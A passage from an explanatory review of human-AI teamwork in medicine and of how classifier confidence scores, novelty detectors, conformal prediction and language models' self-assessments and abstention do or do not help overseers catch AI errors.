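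Reviews limited to medicine can look much more positive. In *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (2026), Strong, Rogers and colleagues reviewed 140 studies and found that 86% reported favourable results. But the studies usually compared teams with clinicians alone, which is the easier test, and some of the favourable results concerned speed or user acceptance instead of accuracy. The review also cites a synthesis of 52 clinical studies in which teams seldom beat both partners. Some tools don't pass even the easier test. *Deep Learning Algorithms Versus Radiologists in Digital Breast Tomosynthesis*, a meta-analysis of three-dimensional breast imaging, found no significant improvement when either junior or senior radiologists had AI help.

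### Combining judgements on a new topic

If people are bad at weighing an AI's advice, a formula could do it for them. Agarwal and colleagues calculated that the best combination of a radiologist's estimate and the AI's would have an AUROC of 0.88, compared with 0.85 for the AI alone. But finding the right weights requires past cases with known answers, and weights that work on one topic can fail on another.

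Suppose a person's estimates are typically off by 10 points, and an AI's by 5. If their errors are independent, the best weights are 80% for the AI and 20% for the person. The table shows what happens when they move to a new topic where the AI is typically off by 20 points.

| Topic | Person alone | 80% weight on AI | 20% weight on AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old topic, independent errors | 10 | 4.5 | 8.1 |
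| New topic, independent errors | 10 | 16.1 | 8.9 |
| New topic, errors correlated at 0.8 | 10 | 17.6 | 11.5 |

On the new topic, keeping the old weights is much worse than ignoring the AI. Giving the AI a cautious weight of 20% still helps, but only if the AI and the person don't tend to make the same mistakes.

Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, prove a general version of this result. They consider someone who knows how accurate their own estimates are and how those estimates relate to the AI's, but doesn't know how accurate the AI is on the topic at hand. If the AI is at least somewhat informative and its errors aren't positively correlated with the person's, putting some weight on its advice is guaranteed to help. If the errors are positively correlated, a guarantee is possible only if the AI is accurate enough, and the person inaccurate enough,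 to make up for the correlation. Someone who knew exactly how accurate the AI was could benefit from any new information it provided.

Byun and Wilder then measured the correlation for GPT-5 models. It was 0.96 on a set of forecasting questions and 0.22 on predictions of the results of social science experiments. Some correlation is unavoidable in forecasting, since an event nobody could foresee makes everyone wrong in the same direction. The researchers tried several prompts to make the models' errors less like people's, but the correlation became negative only when they asked for contrarian reasoning about the social science experiments. In that case, combining the models' predictions with people's reduced the squared error by about 6% compared with the best use of the human predictions alone.

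### Fixed workflows in hospitals

Experiments usually last a few hours, while clinicians may use the same system for years. Goldsmith-Pinkham (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, followed nearly 400 radiologists as a hospital system introduced software for detecting pulmonary embolisms (blood clots in the lungs). The radiologists rejected 30% of the clots it flagged at first and 12% by the second year. Some still rejected about half, while others accepted nearly all.

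The drop could mean that the radiologists learned to use good advice, that the software improved, or that they stopped checking as carefully. Patient mortality didn't change, even though monthly scans per radiologist nearly doubled. That is reassuring, but this wasn't a randomized trial, and mortality is too blunt a measure to reveal a modest number of missed clots or unnecessary treatments.

MASAI, a Swedish trial of breast cancer screening, randomized about 106,000 women. In one group, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the other, an AI gave each mammogram a risk score, and a second radiologist read only those with the highest scores. The radiologists could see the scores and the AI's marks on suspicious areas. Radiologists in the AI group did 44% fewer readings but found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 in the other group.

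The final results, published in *The Lancet* in 2026, also included interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between a clear screening and the next scheduled one. The AI group had 1.55 per 1,000 women and the other group had 1.76, so the AI group's rate met the trial's standard for being no worse. Radiologists correctly cleared 98.5% of healthy women in both groups.

This workflow can succeed even if no radiologist recognises any of the AI's errors. In a hypothetical set of 100,000 mammograms with 600 cancers, the AI puts 10,000 mammograms in its high-risk group, including 480 of the cancers, and wrongly ranks the other 120 cancers as lower risk. One radiologist catches 70% of cancers and two catch 85%. If two radiologists read every mammogram, they find 510 cancers in 200,000 readings. If only the high-risk group gets a second reading, they find 492 in 110,000 readings, which saves almost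 half the readings but misses 18 more cancers.

The workflow can also find more cancers than reading everything twice. In the invented example, almost 5% of the high-risk group have cancer, compared with about 0.1% of the rest. Radiologists seem to catch a larger share of cancers when cancer is common, as the previous section described, and the AI's marks may help too. If two radiologists catch 95% of the cancers in the high-risk group, the total number found rises to 540. Nobody has noticed that the AI left 120 cancers out of the high-risk group, but a radiologist still reads each of those mammograms and finds 84 of the cancers.

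A workflow can also limit which of an AI's errors reach patients. *Real-world diagnostic performance of artificial intelligence in skin cancer screening* describes how one British hospital trust handled 1,230 suspicious skin lesions. After the AI's assessment, 711 went straight to an appointment with a dermatologist. Another dermatologist reviewed the remaining 519 and either discharged the patient or arranged an appointment. The AI therefore couldn't discharge anyone by itself. If it wrongly suspected cancer, the usual result was an unnecessary appointment.

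These designs rely on the AI's average performance, which a trial can measure, instead of a judgment about each case. But that average can change. If a new scanner made the AI's risk scores unreliable, radiologists reading one mammogram at a time might not notice, so someone would have to keep monitoring results across the whole programme.

### One failure or two

The experiments suggest that over-reliance and under-reliance are mainly the same failure to tell good advice from bad, although they look like opposite biases and the usual remedies are to make people more sceptical in one case and more trusting in the other. How much people rely on advice in general determines which error is more common. The nurses studied by Choudhury and colleagues accepted half of the wrong recommendations, while the dermatologists ignored most of the right ones, but neither group was good at telling right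 recommendations from wrong ones.

In the dermatology results, doctors who trusted the AI more were more likely to follow both its correct and its wrong advice, while those with more experience were less likely to follow either. Trust and experience changed how much they relied on the AI in general, so each improved their response to one kind of advice and worsened their response to the other.

The radiologists made both kinds of error, giving the AI too little weight overall and still letting it mislead them. Telling them to trust it more would help in some cases and do more harm in others. In the earlier example, the ideal estimate was 25% and the radiologist's was about 50%. If the radiologist gave the AI's evidence full weight but still treated it as independent, the estimate would rise to 73%.

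How much clinicians rely on the AI overall still matters when one of the two is much stronger. The dermatologists could have gained 14 points just by copying the AI, but that would only have made them as accurate as the AI. Doing better requires some way of telling which cases the AI gets wrong, and if clinicians can't do this reliably, the information has to come from another source.

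## Confidence scores and novelty detectors

Clinicians who can't tell good advice from bad need a signal other than their own judgment, and the AI itself is the obvious place to look for one. Many of the medical systems described so far are classifiers, which choose one label from a fixed list, such as "benign" or "malignant". The numbers a classifier computes to reach its answer give some indication of how likely that answer is to be right. Separate software can also check how closely a new input resembles the classifier's training data.

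### From raw scores to a probability

Suppose a classifier has to label a photo as a cat, a dog or a fox. Its last layer produces one raw score, or logit, for each label, say 4 for cat, 2 for dog and 1 for fox. Logits can be any size, so the softmax function turns them into probabilities that add up to 1:

probability of label *k* = exp(*z*ₖ) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ)

Here *z*ₖ is the logit for label *k*, and the sum covers all the labels. The exponentials of 4, 2 and 1 are about 54.6, 7.4 and 2.7, which add up to 64.7. Dividing each by the total gives 84% for cat, 11% for dog and 4% for fox. The highest of these, 84%, is the classifier's softmax confidence.

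The formula doesn't ensure that the classifier is right on 84% of such photos. In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) found that the networks of the time were usually overconfident. Even after a network labels nearly all its training examples correctly, training can still reduce the penalty it minimises by pushing the probabilities closer to 100%. For one network that sorted small photos into 100 categories, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 16.5 percentage points.

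The remedy they recommend, temperature scaling, divides every logit by the same number *T* before applying softmax:

probability of label *k* = exp(*z*ₖ/*T*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ/*T*)

Developers choose the *T* that gives the correct labels the highest overall probability on examples kept out of training. A *T* above 1 makes the classifier less confident. If *T* is 2, the logits for the photo become 2, 1 and 0.5, and the probabilities become 63%, 23% and 14%. For the network with 100 categories, fitting this one number cut the gap from 16.5 points to 1.3.

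### What recalibration leaves unchanged

The table shows what happens to the classifier's confidence in "cat" for three photos, including the one above.

| Photo | Logits (cat, dog, fox) | Confidence before scaling | Confidence with *T* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5, 2, 1 | 94% | 74% |
| 2 | 4, 2, 1 | 84% | 63% |
| 3 | 4, 2.5, −4 | 82% | 67% |

Average confidence falls from 87% to 68%, which is about right if the classifier labels two-thirds of such photos correctly. The top label never changes, so accuracy stays the same.

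The ranking of cases mostly stays the same too. With only two labels, confidence depends on the gap between two logits, and dividing every gap by the same number can't change their order. AUROC, which measures how well a score ranks right answers above wrong ones, therefore doesn't change. With three or more labels, some cases can swap places, as photos 2 and 3 do. Photo 2 has two plausible alternatives to "cat", which both gain from the scaling, while photo 3 has only one. But the swap adds no information about either photo, and it can make the ranking worse as easily as better.

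A wrong answer given with high confidence therefore still has high confidence after scaling. If the classifier gives a fox logits of 8, 0 and 0, its confidence in "cat" is 99.9% before scaling and 96% after. An overseer who checks only answers below 90% confidence would miss the error either way.

Temperature scaling also depends on the examples used to choose *T*. Guo and colleagues assume that these come from the same distribution as the cases the classifier will later receive. Suppose a new camera takes blurrier photos, and accuracy falls from 67% to 45%. Confidence may fall as well, because blur can bring the logits closer together, but it won't necessarily fall by the right amount.

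### A guarantee that holds on average

Conformal prediction gives a set of labels instead of one, and guarantees how often the set will include the right label. Suppose the developers want it to do so at least 90% of the time, and have 99 labelled photos that they didn't use in training. For each photo, they subtract the probability that the classifier gave to the correct label from 1. They sort the 99 results from smallest to largest and take the 90th, which might be 0.80. For a new photo, the set then includes every label that the classifier gives a probability of at least 0.20.

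With *T* = 2, photo 1 gets the set {cat}, because "dog" has a probability of only 16%. Photo 2 gets {cat, dog}, so the overseer can see that the classifier hasn't narrowed the answer to one label.

In general, with *n* labelled examples and an acceptable miss rate of *α*, the developers take the result in position (*n* + 1)(1 − *α*), rounded up. The guarantee is:

P(the set contains the right label) ≥ 1 − *α*

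The guarantee requires the new photo to be exchangeable with the 99 others, meaning that all 100 are equally likely to have come in any order. The new photo's result is then equally likely to fall in any of the 100 positions, so it has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90, in which case the set includes the right label. This holds even if the classifier is inaccurate or poorly calibrated, though a poor classifier produces larger sets, which are less useful.

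However, the 90% is an average over all cases, so the sets can still be wrong most of the time for some group of cases. Suppose the sets contain the right label for 95% of ordinary cases and 45% of unusual ones, and a tenth of cases are unusual. Overall coverage is then 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.45, or 90%. If unusual cases later become half of the total, the new cases are no longer exchangeable with the old ones, and coverage drops to 70% without any warning from the method.

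Developers can get a guarantee for each kind of case by calibrating on each kind separately. But they have to know the kinds in advance and have enough labelled examples of each, which is least likely for situations nobody anticipated. A detector that flagged when new inputs stopped resembling the old ones would at least show when to stop relying on the guarantee.

### Measuring how unfamiliar an input is

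The simplest novelty detector flags any input on which the classifier's confidence is low. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) objects that softmax only divides probability among the labels a classifier already has. Given a picture of an aeroplane, a classifier for cats and dogs has to split 100% between "cat" and "dog". If the picture contains features that distinguish cats from dogs, the split may be very uneven, and the classifier will look confident.

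In a test of confidence-based scores on 14 image classifiers, thresholds that let through 95% of familiar images also let through, on average, more than 60% of novel ones. Confidence can also be low on familiar images, such as a photo of several objects for which more than one label is correct.

Another approach measures distance. Before computing its logits, a network represents an image as a list of numbers called features, often several hundred of them. Developers can record the average features *μ* of the training images for each label, and then measure how far the features *φ* of a new image are from that average. The usual measure is the Mahalanobis distance:

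distance² = (*φ* − *μ*)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*φ* − *μ*)

The matrix Σ describes how much each feature normally varies and how the features vary together. With one feature, the formula reduces to ((*φ* − *μ*)/*σ*)², where *σ* is the feature's usual spread. An image 6 units from the average scores 9 if the spread is 2, but 1 if the spread is 6. The detector flags the image if its score is high for every label.

This works only if the network's features distinguish familiar images from novel ones, and training doesn't specifically favour such features. Li and colleagues trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then used its features to detect dogs as novel. Training hadn't required the network to tell cats from dogs, so the two animals' features overlapped heavily, and the Mahalanobis distance achieved an AUROC of only 0.54.

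Generative models seem to avoid this problem because they learn what images look like instead of how to label them. A detector could flag any image that the model gives a low likelihood. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) tested this idea. They trained a model called Glow on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photos of animals and vehicles, and then gave it photos of house numbers.

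Glow assigned the house numbers a higher likelihood than the kind of photo it had trained on. In bits per dimension, where a lower figure means a more likely image, house numbers averaged 2.389, new CIFAR-10 photos 3.464, and the training photos 3.386. Each image has 3,072 colour values, so the gap between the house numbers and the new photos is about 3,300 bits per image. Two other types of generative model produced the same error, though a Glow model trained on house numbers didn't assign CIFAR-10 photos a higher likelihood.

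One reason is that the most likely image may not be typical. For example, if images are made of 3,072 independent values, each following a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the most likely image is a blank one with a 0 everywhere. Almost every real sample lies about 55 units away from that image and looks nothing like it. Nalisnick and colleagues give a similar explanation of their result for a simplified version of Glow. House numbers vary less than CIFAR-10 photos around a similar average, which puts them closer to the center of the model's learned distribution.

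### When a detector can learn to recognise novelty

Better methods might fix some of these failures, but every method has limits. In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) asked when a detector can learn to recognise novel inputs from familiar examples alone. An extended version, *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024), gives the conditions in detail.

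Novelty detection counts as "learnable" only if a single method, given enough familiar examples, can get as close as we like to the best available detector. It must do so for every combination of familiar and novel data that we consider possible.

No novelty detector can succeed if we allow every combination of familiar and novel data. The two may overlap, so that the same image could belong to either, and we can't learn from the training examples how common that image is among novel inputs.

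Novelty detection can be unlearnable even if familiar and novel inputs never overlap. Fang and colleagues prove this for detectors of limited complexity, which include ordinary neural networks. They assume that for any input, at least one available detector would classify it as novel, and that there is no limit on how many different inputs a detector can classify as familiar. Detection can be unlearnable because any collection of familiar examples has gaps. A gap might contain familiar inputs too rare to have turned up yet, or novel ones, and the training examples look the same in both cases.

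The results showing that novelty detection can be learned restrict the data that can occur. If there are only finitely many kinds of familiar data and the inputs stay within a bounded range, detection is learnable exactly when, for each kind of familiar data, one detector can do nearly as well as possible on that data and on all the novel data that might come with it.

Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) refined this result in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*. They showed that ruling out overlap between familiar and novel inputs isn't enough to make detection learnable, even if detectors can be arbitrarily complex and the number of examples needed can depend on the data. But detection becomes learnable if there is also a fixed minimum distance between the two kinds of input, or if either kind is spread smoothly instead of being concentrated at isolated points.

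A detector depends on an assumption about how novel inputs will differ from familiar ones. *A Comparative Study of Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) mentions chest X-rays that end up by mistake in a system for photographs of the retina. A clinic can safely assume a large difference if it wants to catch those X-rays, but not if it is worried about a slight change in its camera.

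### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong answers

Even a detector that recognised every unfamiliar input would be a poor guide to errors. In every 100 cases, the invented AI from the first section makes four errors on the ten unusual cases and 4.5 on the ordinary ones. A perfect novelty detector flags four wrong answers and six right ones, and misses the other 4.5 errors. It has an AUROC of 1 for novelty but only 0.70 for errors. If the AI were equally accurate on both kinds of case, the AUROC for errors would fall to 0.5.

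The six correct answers that the detector flags are responses to strange inputs that the AI handles well. An overseer who rejects them because of the detector is relying on the AI too little. Li and colleagues point out that developers often want a classifier to cope with unfamiliar inputs, such as scans from another hospital, rather than flag them. The two aims can conflict. When the researchers trained a network to be uncertain about a varied set of outliers, its accuracy on altered versions of familiar images fell by more than 10%.

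The 4.5 missed errors are on ordinary-looking inputs. Softmax confidence is more likely to catch these errors, because an image that falls between two familiar labels gets similar logits for both. It can't catch the fox with logits of 8, 0 and 0, and the distance detector will miss the fox too if its features resemble those of the training cats.

### How often detectors catch errors in medical images

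In *Evaluating Reliability in Medical DNNs*, Anthony and Kamnitsas (2024) measured both abilities in the same experiment. They trained classifiers on breast ultrasound images without written annotations and on skin photos without rulers, then tested 16 detectors on images with annotations or rulers. The table shows the AUROCs of two detectors for one type of network.

| Images | Detector | AUROC for novelty | AUROC for errors |
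|---|---|---|---|
| Breast ultrasound | Softmax confidence | 0.56 | 0.66 |
| Breast ultrasound | Mahalanobis distance | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| Skin photos | Softmax confidence | 0.49 | 0.64 |
| Skin photos | Mahalanobis distance | 0.77 | 0.62 |

On the ultrasound images, the Mahalanobis distance was the better detector of novelty, but it was barely better than guessing at finding errors. Softmax confidence was only moderately good at finding them, with an AUROC of 0.66. Assuming that the scores for right and wrong answers follow bell curves of equal width, we estimate that a softmax threshold that flags 10% of the right answers would catch about a quarter of the wrong ones. With the Mahalanobis distance, flagging 10% of the right answers would catch about 12% of the wrong ones. The teaching experts described earlier caught 44% of the planted errors while objecting to 10% of the correct outputs,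 though their task was very different.

Anthony and Kamnitsas also edited the rulers and annotations out of the images to see how the predictions changed. Some additions had made the classifier more confident, which helps explain why softmax confidence was so poor at detecting them. In other cases, the classifier was right only because of the addition. Accepting such an answer counts as a success in a test of error detection, even though the classifier would fail on the same patient without the addition. Filtering by both scores made the remaining predictions more accurate and less affected by the additions, but rejected more cases.

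A detector can also miss changes that do a lot of harm. Anthony, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested 40 detectors in *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* and found that most detected ink marks on skin photos better when the ink was a similar colour to the lesions. The Mahalanobis distance had a 31.5% higher AUROC for red ink than for black. This is probably because colour changes mostly affect features that already vary a lot in the training images, and the formula gives those features less weight.

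Yet black ink lowered the classifier's accuracy by 9 percentage points and purple ink by 20. The correlation between the drop in accuracy for each colour and how easily the detector flagged that colour was only 0.39. That figure is very imprecise because it comes from just four colours, but the drop in accuracy for the harder colours is reason enough to want them detected.

Results on everyday photos may not carry over to medicine either. Berger, Paschali and colleagues (2021), in *Confidence-based Out-of-Distribution Detection*, found that detectors that did well on a standard vision test didn't necessarily do well on chest X-rays. A hospital would therefore need to test a detector on its own kind of images, and preferably on the AI's actual errors.

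### Which detector to use

Researchers have had trouble finding a better way to detect errors than softmax confidence. Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, compared methods across many sources of failure, and plain softmax did best overall. *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification* (2022) tested nine confidence scores on six medical datasets and found none that consistently beat softmax confidence.

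Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, compared 22 scores on four collections of small images and reached a similar conclusion. Softmax confidence and closely related scores were best at finding ordinary errors. For novel images, the best score depended on the type of network and on how unfamiliar the images were. With one older type of network, scores computed from the logits did best on images that were only slightly unfamiliar, and scores based on the geometry of the features became more competitive as the images became more unfamiliar. This pattern did not appear with a newer type of network.

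This is awkward for developers, who usually can't test a detector on the novel inputs it will face. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier tried to predict a shortlist of good detectors from the geometry of a network's features alone. Their method worked well when they moved from one type of network to a closely related one. On a set of larger models, its shortlist did about as well as a random one of the same length.

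*A Canary in the Neural Mine* (Shin and Kim, October 2026) improves on softmax confidence by combining it with a second score. To compute this score, the method removes the main directions in which the classifier's features vary, since these mostly repeat what softmax confidence already captures. It then compares what is left with training images that the classifier correctly gave the same label. If the classifier calls a photo a cat, the score measures how unusual the photo is for a cat, instead of how unusual it is in general. A weighted combination of the two scores ranked errors at least as well as softmax alone in 382 of 385 tests, and was only very slightly worse in the other three.

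The improvement can also be tiny. In two versions of the same network, AUROC rose by 0.42 percentage points for the version with less reliable softmax confidence and by 0.08 for the other. The largest gains came on naturally difficult photos, where classifiers make more mistakes. Adding the second score therefore seems to carry little risk, but if the classifier confidently calls a fox a cat, and the fox's remaining features also look typical of cats, the error will still go undetected.

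## What language models know about their own limits

Users have to infer from a classifier's scores whether to trust its answer, but with a language model they can also ask. The model may reply with a percentage, refuse to answer or warn that the question makes no sense. These responses help only if they correlate with whether the model is right.

A language model may be able to judge an answer it has already given, predict before starting whether it will succeed, notice partway through a long task that the work is going wrong, or tell the user what it has noticed. It can have one of these abilities without the others. *Metacognition in LLMs* (Liu, Gani and colleagues, 2026) surveys research on such abilities under the name metacognition, the psychologists' term for monitoring and regulating one's own thinking. Some of the studies it cites conclude that language models show something like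 metacognition, while others find the models' confidence judgments far from effective. The studies may disagree partly because they test different abilities.

### Judging an answer already given

One method is to show a model its own answer and ask whether it is true. Kadavath and colleagues introduced this measure, P(True), in 2022, along with P(IK), the "probability that I know", which a model gives before it answers. In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, Moon (2026) uses a version of P(True) that puts the question in a fresh chat with two lettered options and averages the probability the model assigns to the letter for "correct" over both orders of the options. Steyvers and colleagues used a similar measure in the trivia experiment described earlier.

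Another method is to ask the same question several times. If the answers keep changing, the model is probably guessing. The difficulty is that one answer can have many wordings. Semantic entropy, which Kuhn and colleagues introduced in 2023 and Farquhar and colleagues used to detect false statements in a 2024 paper in *Nature*, therefore groups the answers by meaning and measures how spread out the groups are:

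semantic entropy = −Σ *p*(*m*) log₂ *p*(*m*)

Here *p*(*m*) is the share of answers with meaning *m*. Suppose we ask a model eight times where a composer was born, and it words every answer differently. Four of the answers mean Vienna, two mean Graz and two mean Linz, so the shares are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. The semantic entropy is 0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × 2 + 0.25 × 2, or 1.5 bits. Counting each wording as a separate answer would give 3 bits, the maximum for eight answers. Eight different ways of saying "Vienna" would also give 3 bits by that count, but their semantic entropy is 0.

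The method suits errors like one in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025). The researchers asked DeepSeek-V3, an open model, for one team member's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong, which is the highest possible semantic entropy for three answers.

But if the composer was born in Salzburg and the model answers "Vienna" every time, the semantic entropy is 0, the same as if Vienna were correct. Repeating the question therefore can't show whether the model has learned a fact or a mistake.

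Such errors turned up in a small test on 100 trivia questions by Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*. They asked two models each question once, then three more times. One model repeated four of its nine wrong answers all three times, and the other repeated two of its eight. Some of this repetition could be luck, since a model that gives the same wrong answer 70% of the time will repeat it three times in a row about a third of the time.

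In the same test, the percentage that the models stated with their answers was a much better guide than agreement between repeats. Its AUROC was 0.96 for one model and 0.94 for the other, compared with 0.77 and 0.79 for agreement. Three repeats allow only four levels of agreement, which may partly explain the gap. The stated percentages also depended on how the researchers asked. When they used an equivalent prompt about the same answer, the stated percentage crossed an 80% threshold for between 4% and 9% of the answers.

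### Predicting success before trying

Someone deciding whether to give a model a task needs an estimate of its chance of success before the work begins. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked Llama, GPT and Claude models to estimate their chance of solving each of 1,140 short programming tasks, then had them try. The researchers turned off extended reasoning, because a model could otherwise have solved the task before making its prediction.

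Every model overestimated its success rate, but most were better than chance at distinguishing tasks they could do from tasks they couldn't. Newer and larger models generally weren't better at this, although the Claude models showed a trend towards improvement and less overconfidence. People may not be much better at predicting their own success. Barkan and colleagues cite a study of trivia and hand-drawn illustrations in which language models' predictions were typically at least as accurate as people's.

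The researchers then tested whether the models could use these predictions to make money. They offered each model a series of nine programming contracts, each of which paid $1 for success and cost $1 for failure. The model could decline any contract, and it saw the results of those it had accepted. With a success probability of *p*, the expected profit from accepting is:

*p* × $1 − (1 − *p*) × $1 = $(2*p* − 1)

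A contract is therefore worth accepting if *p* is above 50%. Barkan and colleagues chose the tasks so that each model had an even chance of completing the next one. On average, a model that accepted every contract would break even, and one that always knew which tasks it could do would make 50 cents per contract.

The models' decisions were roughly rational given their estimates of their chances of success, but those estimates were too high. For example, a model that estimates an 80% chance of success on every task would accept every contract, at an estimated profit of 60 cents each, but would only break even.

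GPT-4.1 barely changed its behaviour after seeing its failures, and its profit stayed near zero. Claude Sonnet 3.5 cut the share of contracts it accepted to about half by the fifth contract, and its profit rose. Yet its AUROC didn't improve, so it had not become better at telling which tasks it could do.

Profit can rise without better discrimination. Suppose a model that accepts only the half of contracts it rates most promising takes 70% of those it can complete and 30% of those it can't. Its average profit is 0.5 × $0.70 − 0.5 × $0.30, or 20 cents per contract. If its estimates are all inflated above 50%, it accepts every contract and its average profit falls to zero, even though it ranks the tasks just as well. Feedback that only makes the model more cautious can recover the 20 cents.

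### Checking work during and after the task

A finished piece of work gives a model much more information than a task description does. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, tested whether this helps a model estimate the chance of success. They used 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a set of software problems that on average require changes to 107 lines of code in four files. Three models attempted the tasks, and a separate copy of each estimated the chance of success. The copies could read the code but not run it.

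The researchers collected estimates before the work began and after it was finished. They also tried a prompt that told the reviewer to look for bugs in the finished work before giving an estimate.

| | GPT-5.2 Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual success rate | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Average prediction after ordinary review | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| AUROC before the work | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
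| AUROC after ordinary review | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| AUROC after looking for bugs | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.64 |

All three reviewers were badly overconfident, and seeing the solution didn't appear to help them tell successes from failures. Their AUROCs were slightly lower after an ordinary review than before the work began. With only 100 tasks, each AUROC could easily be off by more than 0.1, so the drop may be due to chance.

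Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible solution reassures the reviewer, much as fluent explanations seem to reassure people. In one task involving a web browser's dark mode, the estimated chance of success before the work was 45%, because the exact names of some settings would be hard to find. The reviewer raised the estimate to 82% after seeing code that looked sensible, but the code failed.

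Looking for bugs brought the predictions closer to the actual success rates. In a task that involved adding an identifier to a library catalogue, an ordinary review gave a one-line fix an 85% chance of success. The reviewer looking for bugs found that a later step would drop the identifier from the output, and gave the fix a 25% chance. The fix failed. Across the three models, the share of failed attempts given at least a 70% chance of success fell from 72% to 45%.

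For GPT-5.2 Codex, however, this was just a general increase in pessimism. The bug-hunting prompt lowered its predictions by 11 points for successful work and 12 points for failed work. Rescaling the ordinary predictions reduced the average gap between confidence and success to 1 point, compared with 30 points under the bug-hunting prompt. The rescaled predictions would still be of little use for choosing which work to check, because an AUROC of 0.58 is close to guessing. For Gemini and Claude, the prompt lowered predictions more for failed work than for successful work, which would help distinguish the two, but these differences could be due to chance.

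Estimates made partway through were no more reliable. Claude's average estimate of its chance of success fell from 58% when a quarter of the work was done to 17% at the three-quarter point, below its actual success rate. The estimate fell by 46 points in attempts that went on to succeed and by 38 in those that failed. An overseer who stopped the agent when its confidence dropped sharply would have been slightly more likely to stop an attempt that was going to succeed than one that was going to fail.

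Barkan and colleagues also asked agents for estimates as they worked, on a different set of 500 software tasks. The Claude Sonnet models they tested became more overconfident as they progressed, the opposite of what happened to Claude in Kaddour and colleagues' experiment. This may be because Barkan and colleagues questioned the agent doing the work instead of a separate copy. Only four of the ten models predicted success significantly better after finishing than after the first step.

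### Newer models that underrate themselves

By contrast, *LLMs don't know who they are* (Variengien, 2026) found in quick experiments that the latest Claude and OpenAI models tended to underestimate their abilities. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Haiku 5.5 gave similar estimates of their own scores on a general index of AI capability, although Haiku is a much weaker model.

The models could search the web and write code to test themselves, but they barely changed their estimates. Most of the changes came from a model working out when its training data ended and inferring that it must be a later release. Variengien suggests that models may base their self-image on descriptions of older AI systems in their training text rather than on their experience of solving hard problems during training.

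These results don't necessarily conflict with the overconfidence described earlier. A model can place itself too low on a general scale and still give itself an 80% chance of fixing a bug that it then fails to fix. The results also don't show how well Fable 5.2 would predict its success on a particular task, which is what an overseer usually needs to know.

### Declining to answer

A model can also show doubt by declining to answer. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* measures how often models do this when they don't know a fact. It gives a point for a right answer, takes one away for a wrong answer and gives nothing for declining, then scales the total to between −100 and 100. It also reports a "hallucination rate", the share of wrong answers among all responses that aren't right.

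In November 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon led with a net score of 54 and a hallucination rate of 11%. These figures imply that it answered about 59% of the questions correctly and 5% wrongly, and declined most of the rest. Claude Fable 5.1 answered more questions correctly, 68%, but its net score was 46, which implies that it got about 22% wrong. Of the questions it didn't answer correctly, it gave a wrong answer to roughly two-thirds.

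An overseer who sees only the questions a model answers would find Gemini right about 93% of the time and Claude about 76%, leaving aside partial answers. Which model is more useful depends on how much harm an error does. If the penalty for a wrong answer were nine points instead of one, the same responses would give Gemini a score of about 18 and Claude about −130.

The hallucination rate means little by itself, because a model that always declines to answer has a rate of zero. In September 2026, MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate, 1%, on the original version of the benchmark, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*.

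Abstention has nevertheless improved a lot. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025) reported that when the benchmark launched, all but three models were more likely to give a wrong answer than a right one. The best net score was 4.8, from Claude 4.1 Opus. The current version isn't directly comparable, but it has dropped questions that had become too easy, and most models score lower on it than on the original, so the change in questions can't explain the rise in scores.

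### Why guessing pays

Kalai and colleagues argue that models guess partly because the usual tests reward it. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know". On such a test, an answer with a 5% chance of being right earns 0.05 points on average, while abstaining earns zero. A developer who trains a model to score well therefore has a reason to train it to guess.

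Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above a threshold *t*, and deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. If the answer has a probability *p* of being right, the expected score is:

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

Multiplying this by 1 − *t* gives *p* − *t*, so answering beats abstaining exactly when *p* is greater than *t*. With a threshold of 75%, a wrong answer loses 3 points, and an answer with an 80% chance of being right gains an average of 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points. With a threshold of 90%, a wrong answer loses 9 points, and the same answer loses 1 point on average. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) uses a rescaled version of this rule and notes that the rule gives a model an incentive to abstain but doesn't ensure that the model can accurately estimate its chance of being right.

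False answers also come from a model's initial training. Kalai and colleagues prove that a model trained to imitate text will make some errors even if the text contains none. For example, a model can't work out a birthday it hasn't learned, because birthdays follow no pattern. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, we should expect the model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong after this initial training. Later training could teach it to abstain on those, but scoring that penalises abstention discourages this. The argument shows why guessing earns a higher score than abstaining, but not how much of current models' guessing is due to scoring.

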